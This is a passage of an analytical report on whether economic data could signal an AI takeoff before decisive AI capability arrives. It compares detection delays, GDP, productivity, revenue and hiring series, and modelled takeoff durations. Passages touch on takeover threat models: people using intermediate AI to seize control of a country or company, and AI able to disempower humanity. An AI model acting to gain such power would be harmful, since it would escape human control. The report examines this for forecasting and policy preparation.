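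It is easy to attribute faster productivity growth to AI before the evidence supports doing so. When productivity growth reached 4.9% in one quarter of 2025, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked it to heavy business investment in AI. In May 2026, the Productivity Institute found that the case for a productivity revival had strengthened, but that AI adoption was still limited, with only early signs of benefit at a few large firms outside the technology sector. A broad rise in productivity is hard to attribute to AI when most firms barely use it.

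Faster growth should be easier to attribute to AI if the increase is large and lasts. A recovery can produce one or two quarters of very fast growth, but it ends once people are back at work. No ordinary recovery would keep growth ten points above normal for several years. After a ten-point jump, the first quarter of data is enough to show that something has happened, but ruling out a rebound or a construction boom might take three or four more. That could lengthen the delay from four months to more than a year.

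### How much proof is enough?

Analysts can shorten q by tolerating more false alarms. With σ = 2.7 and the corrected threshold, the trade-off looks like this:

| Average time between false alarms | Delay for a one-point rise | Delay for a three-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 quarters | 3 quarters |
| 25 years | 21 quarters | 5 quarters |
| 100 years | 36 quarters | 7 quarters |

A lower standard of evidence saves years when the increase in growth is small, but only a couple of quarters when it is large. It saves no time for a ten-point increase, because analysts have to wait for one quarter's data anyway.

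Someone using Kahn and Rich's model who acted at a probability of 69% would have recognised the acceleration a year earlier than someone who waited for 95%, but would also have announced a productivity boom in 1977 and again in 1986.

Other evidence can reduce the number of quarters of data needed to detect faster growth. If growth rises by three percentage points, an analyst who starts with even odds that it has risen needs about five quarters, on average, to become 95% sure. Starting from a 1% chance, the analyst needs about 12. Someone who already knew that AI companies had automated their own research would reasonably start with higher odds and need fewer quarters, but the growth figures would then mostly confirm a warning they already had.

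The right standard depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In the 1970s, policymakers didn't see that growth had slowed, so they overestimated how fast the economy could grow. Many economists think the low interest rates that followed contributed to double-digit inflation. Missing a warning about AI could lead to irreversible harm, but a false warning might lead a government to halt valuable work because of an ordinary recovery, and would make the next warning harder to believe.

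If missing a real shift would be nine times as harmful as reacting to a false one, it makes sense to act once the probability passes 10%. The ratio differs between actions, so a government can set a different threshold for each. Asking AI companies for confidential data on their internal progress causes little disruption, and one or two quarters of unusual growth could justify it. Stopping their training runs would be far more disruptive and calls for stronger evidence, which growth data alone might take years to provide.

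## Which economic series move first, and what do they show in late 2026?

Growth figures respond slowly to AI because they cover the whole economy, and AI is still a small part of it. Series that track AI more directly should move sooner. Some record spending on AI, such as data centre construction, which reflects what investors expect from it. Others come closer to measuring what AI already produces, such as the work customers pay it to do. Both kinds of activity can raise GDP, but only output from using AI counts towards the growth shift.

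| Series | What it measures | Wait for data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company revenue | What customers pay for AI | Irregular, since companies choose when to disclose it | Price wars lower it, and suppliers who finance their customers inflate it |
| Data-centre investment | Spending ahead of AI's use | About a month, with GDP | Much of the money goes on imports |
| Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs | Work that AI may be doing instead | About six weeks | Other causes can reduce the same hiring |
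| Capital share of income | How much of output goes to owners, not workers | About five weeks | It was rising long before generative AI |
| Long-term interest rates | What investors expect | Same day | Central banks and government borrowing also move them |

### What AI companies earn

At the end of 2025, a leading AI company's annualized revenue was about $20 billion and growing roughly fourfold a year. At that pace it would pass $1 trillion in late 2028 and reach $100 trillion, the size of today's world economy, in early 2032. One company's revenue can't plausibly reach that level in an economy of today's size, so well before 2032 either its revenue growth will slow sharply or the whole economy will grow fast enough for everyone to notice.

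Revenue has since exceeded that trend. *Anthropic Discloses Q2 2026 Revenue Tracking at $10.9B* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and told investors to expect $10.9 billion in the second. The company's second-quarter projection equals $43.6 billion a year, compared with about $34 billion a year at mid-quarter under the fourfold trend. In August, the AI Futures Project used five- to sevenfold annual growth as its central assumption. The table projects revenue at each growth rate.

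| Annual revenue at the end of | Fourfold growth from $20 billion | Fivefold growth from Anthropic's Q2 figure | Sevenfold growth from Anthropic's Q2 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $80 billion | $120 billion | $150 billion |
| 2027 | $320 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.3 trillion | $3 trillion | $7 trillion |

At fourfold growth, the company would add almost $1 trillion of revenue during 2028, about 1% of world output. At the faster rates, it would add $0.5 trillion to $0.9 trillion during 2027. If revenue were a good measure of output, a growth shift in 2027 or 2028 would be plausible.

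AI revenue is only a rough measure. A firm that cancels a $1 million software contract and buys $1 million of AI raises AI revenue but not GDP. A firm that pays $1 for AI to do an hour of skilled work gains far more than the revenue figure shows. Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's August forecast said that competition between several equally good developers could push revenue down however capable their models became. They also said that a lot of revenue in 2026 came from corporate trials and from computing deals that suppliers had financed themselves, so revenue could keep rising even if AI did little useful work.

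The AI Futures Project used revenue to forecast the automation of coding, which precedes month zero. It fitted the leading developer's annual revenue, R, to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, E:

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/k)

where R₀ and E₀ are today's values and k is the number of index points that go with a tenfold rise in revenue. So far k has been about 15, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue has grown tenfold a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow, and their assumption of five- to sevenfold growth implies a k of about 18 to 21. They then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder, and used the formula to find the matching index score. If the answer were ten times today's revenue, for example, the company would get there in 14 to 17 months at the current pace of progress.

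Tying revenue to capability instead of the calendar means the forecast can account for a slowdown in data-centre construction or for AI speeding up its own research. It still leaves out other things that affect revenue, such as how many chips a company reserves for customers and how much profit it makes on each sale. The forecasters gave more weight to coding uplift, partly because they had a clearer idea of what level of uplift would correspond to full automation. Revenue, uplift and time horizons all gave similar dates, but the three forecasters' final medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

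In hindsight, revenue may have been an early sign of the faster progress that METR reported in November. Revenue that grows tenfold in a year multiplies by about 1.8 each quarter, and Anthropic's projection implied a quarterly factor of 2.3. But a few large contracts can produce that much growth in one quarter, and the forecasters moved their dates sharply only after METR had seen internal evidence.

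### How much of the GDP surge came from AI?

The BEA reports that American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) links the large upward revision to spending on AI data centres and software, and to consumer spending.

The third-quarter growth may not be the start of a growth shift, because the previous three quarters were weak. Growth was 0.2% at the end of 2025, during the government shutdown, and 2.1% at the start of 2026. The four quarters average 2.2%, well below the 3.1% average since 1947 in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Recent figures also keep changing. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), second-quarter growth was 1.5%, not 2.2%.

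Data centres add less to GDP than their cost suggests. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion. Statisticians then subtract the imports, so GDP rises by only $4 billion. The economist James Hamilton writes on Econbrowser that AI investment was very strong in the third quarter, but its net contribution was more modest because so much of the equipment was imported. In the first estimate, the biggest change from the previous quarter was in inventories, the goods firms had produced but not yet sold.

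Economists often judge underlying demand by adding consumer spending to private fixed investment, a sum that grew by 5.8% in the third quarter. This measure doesn't subtract imports, so it counts the full $10 billion in the example and would badly mislead anyone using it to look for output from AI.

A construction boom also raises growth only while spending keeps rising. If data-centre investment goes from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, the increase adds at most one percentage point to that year's growth. If it then stays at 2%, it adds nothing the next year, even though companies are still building at a record pace. Growth could therefore fall just as the new data centres open and their AI starts to do useful work.

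Some of the extra spending pays for higher prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that data-centre demand has pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs. Software prices have risen too, perhaps because products now include AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation. Unlike real GDP, raw investment totals aren't adjusted for inflation.

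Investment is still a useful early signal of capability, because companies have to buy chips before they can train and run better models. But it is a poor signal of how much those models produce.

### Is output per hour rising?

Productivity should be a better guide to what AI produces, since a construction boom that needs more workers raises hours as well as output. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked did not change. Over the full year, though, it grew only 2.4%. Growth has averaged 2.3% since late 2019, according to BLS, close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

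Productivity growth has recovered from its pre-pandemic slump to roughly its long-run average. Carollo and colleagues think the improvement mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's own effect still seems small. In the earlier test for a three-point rise, one good quarter would add only about 0.5 to a running total that has to reach 4.6.

Productivity in nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0% over the year and their profit per unit of output rose by 18.7%, while manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1%. Nonfinancial corporations include chip designers and cloud companies, so some of the gain may come from selling equipment and computing power for AI rather than from other firms using AI.

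### Are young workers losing out?

Hiring could reveal AI's effects earlier than productivity, because firms can stop recruiting long before they reorganise. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for this in monthly records from the payroll company ADP. It follows a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with, and compares employment by age.

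Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has hardly responded. Firms are mainly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of helping with them.

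The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by about 5.6 percentage points a year before then and about 4.4 points a year afterwards. The faster AI progress inside laboratories has not yet produced faster displacement in this series.

AI may not be the only cause of the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. That explanation has weakened, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or allow for remote work. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and some of it began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that after the researchers improved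 their data, estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring depend more on how the calculation is set up.

Other researchers disagree about the cause. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note, cites a Danish study that found the same age pattern but no link to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. Another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work. A third finds that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't.

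Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect on total output would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford lab's ADP sample, and the two most exposed groups of occupations made up 66%. If young people are spread across occupations like everyone else, about 5% of all workers are both young and exposed. A 19% shortfall among them is slightly under 1% of all jobs. If AI did all the missing work, it would have saved only about a quarter of a percent of labour a year since 2022, which is too little to detect in growth data within any useful time.

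Hiring can move years before GDP does, but it is hard to interpret. A widening gap in hiring could come from AI taking over entry-level office work, which is weak evidence about whether AI can take over AI research.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In 2021, the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a singularity, a point after which improvements in computing and AI would make growth accelerate rapidly. Nordhaus proposed six signs to look for:

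1. Capital, such as machines and software, can replace labour easily enough that firms spend a growing share of their costs on it as it gets cheaper.
2. Productivity growth rises.
3. The owners of capital receive a growing share of income.
4. The stock of capital grows faster than output, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
5. Computers and software make up a growing share of capital.
6. More productivity growth escapes the official accounts.

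The tests follow from a simple model. Normally, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines can do the workers' jobs, output becomes proportional to capital, and the economy can grow by saving and building more. The growth rate is then

g = s × a − d

where, in this formula only, s is the share of output that people save and invest, a is the annual output from each dollar of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. With s = 25%, a = $0.40 and d = 5%, growth is 5% a year. If better AI doubles a to $0.80, growth rises to 15%. As AI keeps improving, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

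In 2021 Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates three of his six tests every month: productivity, the capital share and the share of computers and software in capital. It leaves out the first and sixth because they are hard to measure regularly, and the fourth, the capital-to-output ratio, because it could move either way. The ratio would rise if data centres multiplied before they produced much, but it would fall once each dollar of capital produced more.

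The lab adds other indicators, including output growth, interest rates and energy use, for a total of 12. Two of them measure the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital, counting every stage of the supply chain. If that share reached 100%, machines could make the product, and everything needed to make it, without human labour.

### What counts as strong evidence?

To rate an indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to pre-2020 data, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far the series tends to stray from it. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019 and checks where the latest one-year average falls among them. A reading at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory. Everything else is neutral.

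The latest ratings are from 1 July 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; labour productivity; total factor productivity; both supply-chain measures; total energy use |

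The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present." Its May ratings were slightly lower, with three mild indicators instead of four.

Six of the 12 indicators score mild or strong, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance if nothing had changed and the simulations were accurate. But the lab keeps its simulated paths centred on the trend's 2010 value, so any series that simply kept rising after 2010 will look unusual by 2026. For example, a hypothetical share that rises by 0.2 percentage points a year and usually strays about one point from its trend would be 3.2 points above its 2010 value by 2026, far beyond the 95th percentile, even if AI had no effect.

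The lab does this deliberately because it counts a persistent trend as evidence. By the lab's own account, both strong indicators are continuing long-running upward trends. Workers' record-low share of output is consistent with automation, but that share can also fall when profits rise for other reasons. The rating would be more informative about AI if it measured the change from the previous trend.

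The ratings split between spending and output. Three of the four indicators rated mild concern computing equipment, software and electricity, which an AI building boom would raise. The three direct measures of growth in output and productivity are all rated neutral. The strong third quarter came after these ratings, but the lab averages growth over one year, and GDP growth of about 2.2% on that basis would probably leave the output growth rating unchanged.

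### What do interest rates reveal?

Interest rates are the only series here that could move before AI changes either spending or output. In the standard economic model, the real interest rate (after inflation) is

rate = ρ + γ × g

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more.

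Suppose investors see a 20% chance that AI adds ten percentage points to growth during the second half of the next decade. Average expected growth over the decade then rises by one point. If γ is 1, the ten-year real rate should also rise by about one point, years before the growth arrives.

The Stanford lab uses the yield on inflation-protected ten-year American government bonds. It raised this indicator from neutral in June to mild in July, describing rates as elevated but not clearly outside their historical range. Elevated rates could have other explanations. Brown notes that consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October and that strong growth could give the Federal Reserve more room to raise rates. Borrowing to build data centres would also push rates up, even if the investment later failed.

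Investors can only price in what they know, so an AI company that kept its best system secret wouldn't move the bond market, however close it was to automating its research. A rise in interest rates is also ambiguous, because people might save less whether they expected a boom or feared a catastrophe.

### Hidden effects or small ones?

Between September 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times. The AI Futures Project, which cites these figures, thinks employees probably overestimate the effect. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Yet American productivity barely grew in the first quarter of 2026. AI may already be changing the economy in ways that statistics miss, or it may not have changed it much yet.

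In *Now you see it, now you don't*, Khanna (2026) reports Nobel laureate Michael Spence's view that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics. Free or very cheap services can benefit people without adding much to GDP. The Stanford lab has no regular measure of gains outside the official accounts.

For the economy as a whole, though, the evidence favours small effects. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. By Korinek and colleagues' earlier estimate, people were using AI for about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. If AI halved the labour needed for that work, the saving would be 0.7% of all labour, spread over several years. Anthropic's projected second-quarter revenue, annualised, was about 0.04% of world output. Even if customers gained ten times what they paid, the benefit would be less than half a percent of world output.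 Effects this small could be lost in the noise even if official statistics miss little.

National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at what it costs, because nobody buys it. If AI lets an AI company make twice as much progress with the same researchers and chips, measured output stays the same until the company sells something better. So AI research, the activity that matters most for the start of takeoff, can accelerate without directly affecting GDP.

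The neutral readings on growth are therefore weak evidence against a takeoff starting soon. Suppose an observer thinks such readings are 95% likely if AI research is decades from full automation, and 80% likely if it is a year away. If the observer started with even odds between the two, they would now put the chance that full automation is a year away at about 46%. A sharp rise in revenue or productivity at firms that use AI but don't sell it would be more informative, provided it came from work done with AI and not from spending on more data centres.

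## Under which assumptions does the economic warning come first?

Output data for 2026 show no clear growth shift. A later shift could still give warning if s + q + p is less than T.

The four cases below are worked examples, not forecasts. They take their durations from the models, but the combinations and arithmetic are new to this report. All four assume that statistical offices publish within one month (p = 1). The first three also assume that decisive capability arrives once software efficiency has doubled ten times after month zero. That is a fairly low bar, equal to only 15 months of overall AI progress at the recent pace on Davidson and Houlden's measure.

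The detection delay depends on how much growth rises:

| Rise in annual growth | Months of data (q) | Total delay (q + p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 63 | 64 |
| 3 points | 19 | 20 |
| 10 points | 3 | 4 |

The one-point figure uses the corrected threshold, and the three-point figure uses the simple formula with noise of 2.5 points. With the corrected threshold, the three-point figure would be 15 months of data, but that threshold ignores that one quarter's noise tends to carry over into the next. Using 15 months would add four months to every three-point lead below.

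### Three cases with a three-point rise

| Case | T | s | Warning arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fast takeoff, late growth | 6 months | +12 | Month 32 | −26 months |
| 2. Fast takeoff, early growth | 6 months | −24 | Month −4 | +10 months |
| 3. Slow takeoff, late growth | 54 months | +12 | Month 32 | +22 months |

The software model produces the six-month takeoff when r = 1.2 and the first doubling takes one month. In Case 1, growth starts to rise six months after decisive capability. Better statistics can't help, because even an economist who saw every transaction the day it happened would get the warning six months late.

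In Case 2, businesses adopt weaker AI two years before AI research is fully automated. Published data establish the shift four months before month zero, which leaves ten months before decisive capability. The takeoff is as fast as in Case 1, so the warning comes earlier only because growth starts earlier.

If AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2027, Case 2 can no longer occur, because growth would have had to rise by three percentage points at the end of 2025 and American GDP shows no such rise. If growth rose by three points today, the warning would have the same lead only if AI research were not fully automated before December 2028.

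Case 3 uses r = 0.7, which gives a T of 54 months. That leaves plenty of time for a warning, but it assumes a fixed stock of chips and no penalty for parallel work. With the median penalty from Davidson and Houlden, the same ten doublings take 15 months and the lead becomes −17 months. If companies instead kept adding chips and overall progress merely continued at its recent pace, ten doublings' worth of progress would also take 15 months. A T of several years is therefore hard to defend unless decisive capability requires well over ten doublings.

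### Case 4: the compute-centric path

Davidson's compute-centric model simulates economic output directly. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives separate equations for producing goods and services, hardware research and software research. The results at each step determine how much capital, computing power and automation are available at the next.

In the median path, world output grows by about 9% a year five years before full automation, nearly six percentage points above normal. Detecting a sudden rise of this size takes about two quarters, plus a month for publication. We assume that national growth follows the same path, analysts detect nothing until growth reaches 9%, and the time firms take to adopt AI only delays the path.

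| Deployment lag | Warning relative to full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 53 months before |
| 3 years | 17 months before |
| 4 years and 5 months | At the same time |
| 7 years | 31 months after |

These leads run until full automation of cognitive work, not until month zero. If decisive capability means superintelligence, the lead might be up to a year longer, on Davidson's estimate. If decisive capability arrives as soon as AI can do all AI research, the lead is shorter, because AI can probably do that before it can do all other cognitive work.

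In this model, the path gives so much warning partly because output accelerates well before software does. According to *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, the median doubling time for software falls only from 2.9 years to 2.4 between ten and five years before full automation, while the doubling time for world output more than halves. Software speeds up sharply only at the end, when its doubling time drops from 1.2 years to 0.2 within one year.

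Current data are hard to reconcile with the warning coming first. The model's updated inputs put full automation around 2030. If it came at the end of that year, growth would already be above 9% on the path without a lag. Growth would look ordinary four years before full automation only if the path had a lag of about six years, and the warning would then come 19 months too late. This comparison combines an old output path with a newer automation date, so it isn't a proper rerun of the model. Still, relying on the 53-month lead means expecting full automation well after 2030.

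### Which combinations work?

The next table applies the rule to other values of T and s. Each cell gives the smallest of the three rises in growth (1, 3 or 10 points) that would give a warning before decisive capability. "None" means even a ten-point rise would be detected too late.

| T | s = −48 | s = −24 | s = −12 | s = 0 | s = +12 | s = +24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 3 | 10 | None | None | None |
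| 6 months | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | None | None |
| 12 months | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | None | None |
| 24 months | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 36 months | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 54 months | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A one-point rise is almost useless as a warning. It gives warning only if it starts several years before decisive capability, and by then AI would probably have produced larger effects. A ten-point jump gives warning if it comes more than four months before decisive capability.

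The break-even value of s is the latest month in which growth can shift without the warning coming too late. It equals T − (q + p):

| T | 1-point rise | 3-point rise | 10-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −61 | −17 | −1 |
| 6 months | −58 | −14 | +2 |
| 12 months | −52 | −8 | +8 |
| 24 months | −40 | +4 | +20 |
| 36 months | −28 | +16 | +32 |
| 54 months | −10 | +34 | +50 |

The lead is the break-even value of s minus the actual s. For example, with T = 24 and a three-point rise in month zero, the lead is four months.

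If AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, the most likely range for s is 6 to 12 months after month zero. At that point, AI use adds its first percentage point to growth, and its contribution would probably keep rising. If the contribution rises by another three points a year, detection takes about as long as for a sudden three-point rise, so T has to exceed roughly 25 to 31 months for the warning to come first. If it rises by one point a year, T has to exceed 40 to 46 months. With a sudden ten-point jump in the same months, T would have to exceed only 10 to 16 months, but the economy would have to change almost immediately.

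### What matters most?

A one-month error has the same effect on the lead whichever assumption it comes from, so the assumptions to worry about are those that could be wrong by years.

| Change in one assumption | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|
| r rises from 1.2 to 2 | 3 months shorter |
| r rises from 0.7 to 1, with no penalty for parallel work | 44 months shorter |
| First doubling takes 3 months instead of 11 days, with r = 1.2 | 17 months longer |
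| Growth shifts in month +24 instead of month −12 | 36 months shorter |
| Analysts allow a false alarm every 100 years instead of every 5, for a one-point rise | 84 months shorter |
| The same change in false alarms, for a three-point rise | 12 months shorter |
| The same change in false alarms, for a ten-point rise | No change |

When software progress accelerates, T is short whatever the exact value of r, so whether the warning comes first depends mostly on the date of the growth shift. In the upper part of the grid, which shows these cases, moving one or two columns to the left can create a warning, but moving down a row usually changes little. A better estimate of how quickly businesses adopt AI would therefore help more in these cases than a better estimate of r.

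When software progress slows down, the length of the takeoff depends heavily on r, the returns to efficiency research. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If those returns determine the pace after month zero and the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take three months at the top of that interval. At the bottom they take about 300 years on fixed hardware, so in practice progress would depend on adding chips. Tadepalli finds that learning the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

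For small rises in growth, most of the delay comes from the amount of data needed to detect them. Around three points, that amount depends heavily on the size of the rise. A two-point rise would need 27 to 43 months of data, depending on the version of the test, a three-point rise 19 months, and a four-point rise about 11. Publication delays hardly matter in any region, since even a long government shutdown adds only two or three months.

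### A different threshold for decisive capability

The threshold of ten doublings is arbitrary, so the table varies it. In every case, chips are fixed, r is constant, the first doubling takes one month, and there is no penalty for parallel work.

| Threshold | Equivalent at the recent pace of AI progress | T if r = 1.2 | T if r = 1 | T if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings | 7.5 months | 4 months | 5 months | 10 months |
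| 10 doublings | 15 months | 6 months | 10 months | 54 months |
| 24 doublings | 3 years | 9 months | 24 months | About 300 years |
| 80 doublings | 10 years | 9 months | 80 months | Far longer |

If progress keeps accelerating, raising the threshold from 10 to 80 doublings adds only about three months to T, because the later doublings pass so quickly. If the pace is constant, the same change adds almost six years. In that case, a three-point rise starting in month 12 gives 48 months of warning with a threshold of 80 doublings, but comes 22 months too late with a threshold of 10.

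The limits to software and Ord's minimum generation time make these figures unreliable over 80 doublings. If each generation took three months, a six-month takeoff would contain only two generations, and each would have to supply five doublings. By Davidson and Houlden's measure, five doublings equal about a fourfold gain in effective compute, which is demanding but plausible. Fitting 80 doublings into nine months would require three generations of 27 doublings each, which is much less believable. With a high threshold and a slow loop, economic data is therefore more likely to give the first warning than the r = 1.2 column suggests.

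There are also reasons to set the threshold much lower. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. This might happen before AI could take power on its own, since willing humans with money, offices and authority would make it easier. Superintelligence might not undo the damage later, because the people who had seized power would control it. If such a takeover became possible in month zero, T would be zero and a three-point rise would have to start at least 20 months earlier.

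Low thresholds still leave some room for economic growth, because AI able to disempower humanity would probably be useful for ordinary work too. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects that AI could perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. It would need to perform only about 6% of them to be worth $3 trillion a year. Companies would also train AI for commercial work while trying to stop it from gaining the ability to take over. This is a good argument that AI could be valuable early, but not that businesses would adopt it early.

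### How much lead would be enough?

A warning that arrives one day before decisive capability has a positive lead but comes too late to be useful. If a response takes R months, the growth shift must come before month T − (q + p) − R.

Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build. They therefore recommend preparing responses in advance and activating them as evidence arrives. The next table uses rough, illustrative durations to show how much difference preparation makes.

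| Response | Time needed | Case 2 (10 months) | Case 3 (22 months) | Case 4, three-year lag (17 months) | Case 4, no lag (53 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a pause that governments have already agreed and can verify | 3 months | In time | In time | In time | In time |
| Pass and enforce a new law | 12 months | Too late | In time | In time | In time |
| Build new safeguards from nothing | 36 months | Too late | Too late | Too late | In time |

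The necessary lead also depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, so defence may keep up. Biology is less favourable to defenders, as Chan and colleagues point out, because a virus copies and spreads itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines much more than it speeds up vaccine distribution.

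Some responses would lengthen T. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's supporters want development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Suppose governments receive the ten-month warning in Case 2 and need six months to impose a slowdown, leaving four months of progress at the old speed. If the slowdown cuts the pace to a tenth, that progress would take 40 months.

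A limit on the pace of AI progress, set in advance, could make the warning come first even in Case 1. Ord lists limits on monthly capability gains among the possible restrictions on self-improving AI. A limit of one software doubling every four months would stretch ten doublings from 6 months to 40. Growth would still shift in month 12 and the warning would still arrive in month 32, but that would now be eight months before decisive capability. Governments would have to enforce the limit without any economic signal, so the growth data would at best help them decide what to do next.

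### Why the probabilities can't simply be multiplied

There are good reasons to think that a short T and a late growth shift are not independent. If they aren't, multiplying one source's probability of a short T by another's probability of a late growth shift won't show how often the warning fails.

Suppose T is equally likely to be 6 or 36 months, and a three-point rise is equally likely to start 24 months before month zero or 12 months after it. The leads are:

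| | s = −24 | s = +12 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 6 months | +10 months | −26 months |
| T = 36 months | +40 months | +4 months |

The warning fails only when a short takeoff coincides with a late shift. If T and s are independent, the warning fails 25% of the time. If 80% of short takeoffs come with a late shift, it fails 40% of the time, even though short takeoffs and late shifts are each as common as before.

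One reason to expect such a link is that a company that reserves its chips for research both shortens T and postpones the economic gains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which capability rises gradually, firms adopt each improvement quickly, and the economy changes a great deal.

The date of month zero is another link between s and T. If businesses adopt AI on a fixed calendar, automating AI research a year earlier makes s 12 months later. In the AI Futures Project's model, an early month zero tends to go with a fast takeoff. If automating AI research a year earlier also shortened T by six months, the lead would shrink by 18 months.

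Economic feedback could work in the other direction. In Davidson and colleagues' model, an early rise in growth helps pay for the research that shortens T. In the related column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and that automating 13% would make growth explosive. Automating a task in hardware research would contribute about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in the production of goods and services.

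On those numbers, growth might double well before AI could do all AI research. Detecting an increase from 2% to 4% would take a little over two years. But the calculation leaves out bottlenecks from work that only people can do, and growth just above the explosion threshold could take decades to become explosive. AI is also currently used for far less than 8% of all work, and using AI for a task falls short of automating it.

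This kind of feedback makes growth come earlier but also shortens takeoff, so it increases the lead only if growth shifts by more than takeoff shortens. For example, if growth comes 12 months earlier and the takeoff duration T shrinks by six months, the lead grows by six months.

If month zero comes late, takeoff could also be short, as Kokotajlo suspects, because of the chips that companies would have accumulated by then. Businesses would also have had more years to adopt weaker systems, and this combination is the favourable one in Case 2. Over long periods, it is therefore uncertain whether a shorter T goes with an earlier or a later s, although if takeoff starts in 2027, most of the arguments link a short T to a late s.

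Forecasters can allow for the link by estimating s separately for fast and slow takeoffs, or by simulating capability and adoption together and counting the runs in which the warning comes first. The compute-centric model already simulates both in each run. To give a useful probability, it would have to include realistic adoption delays and simulated companies that choose between selling their AI and using it for research.
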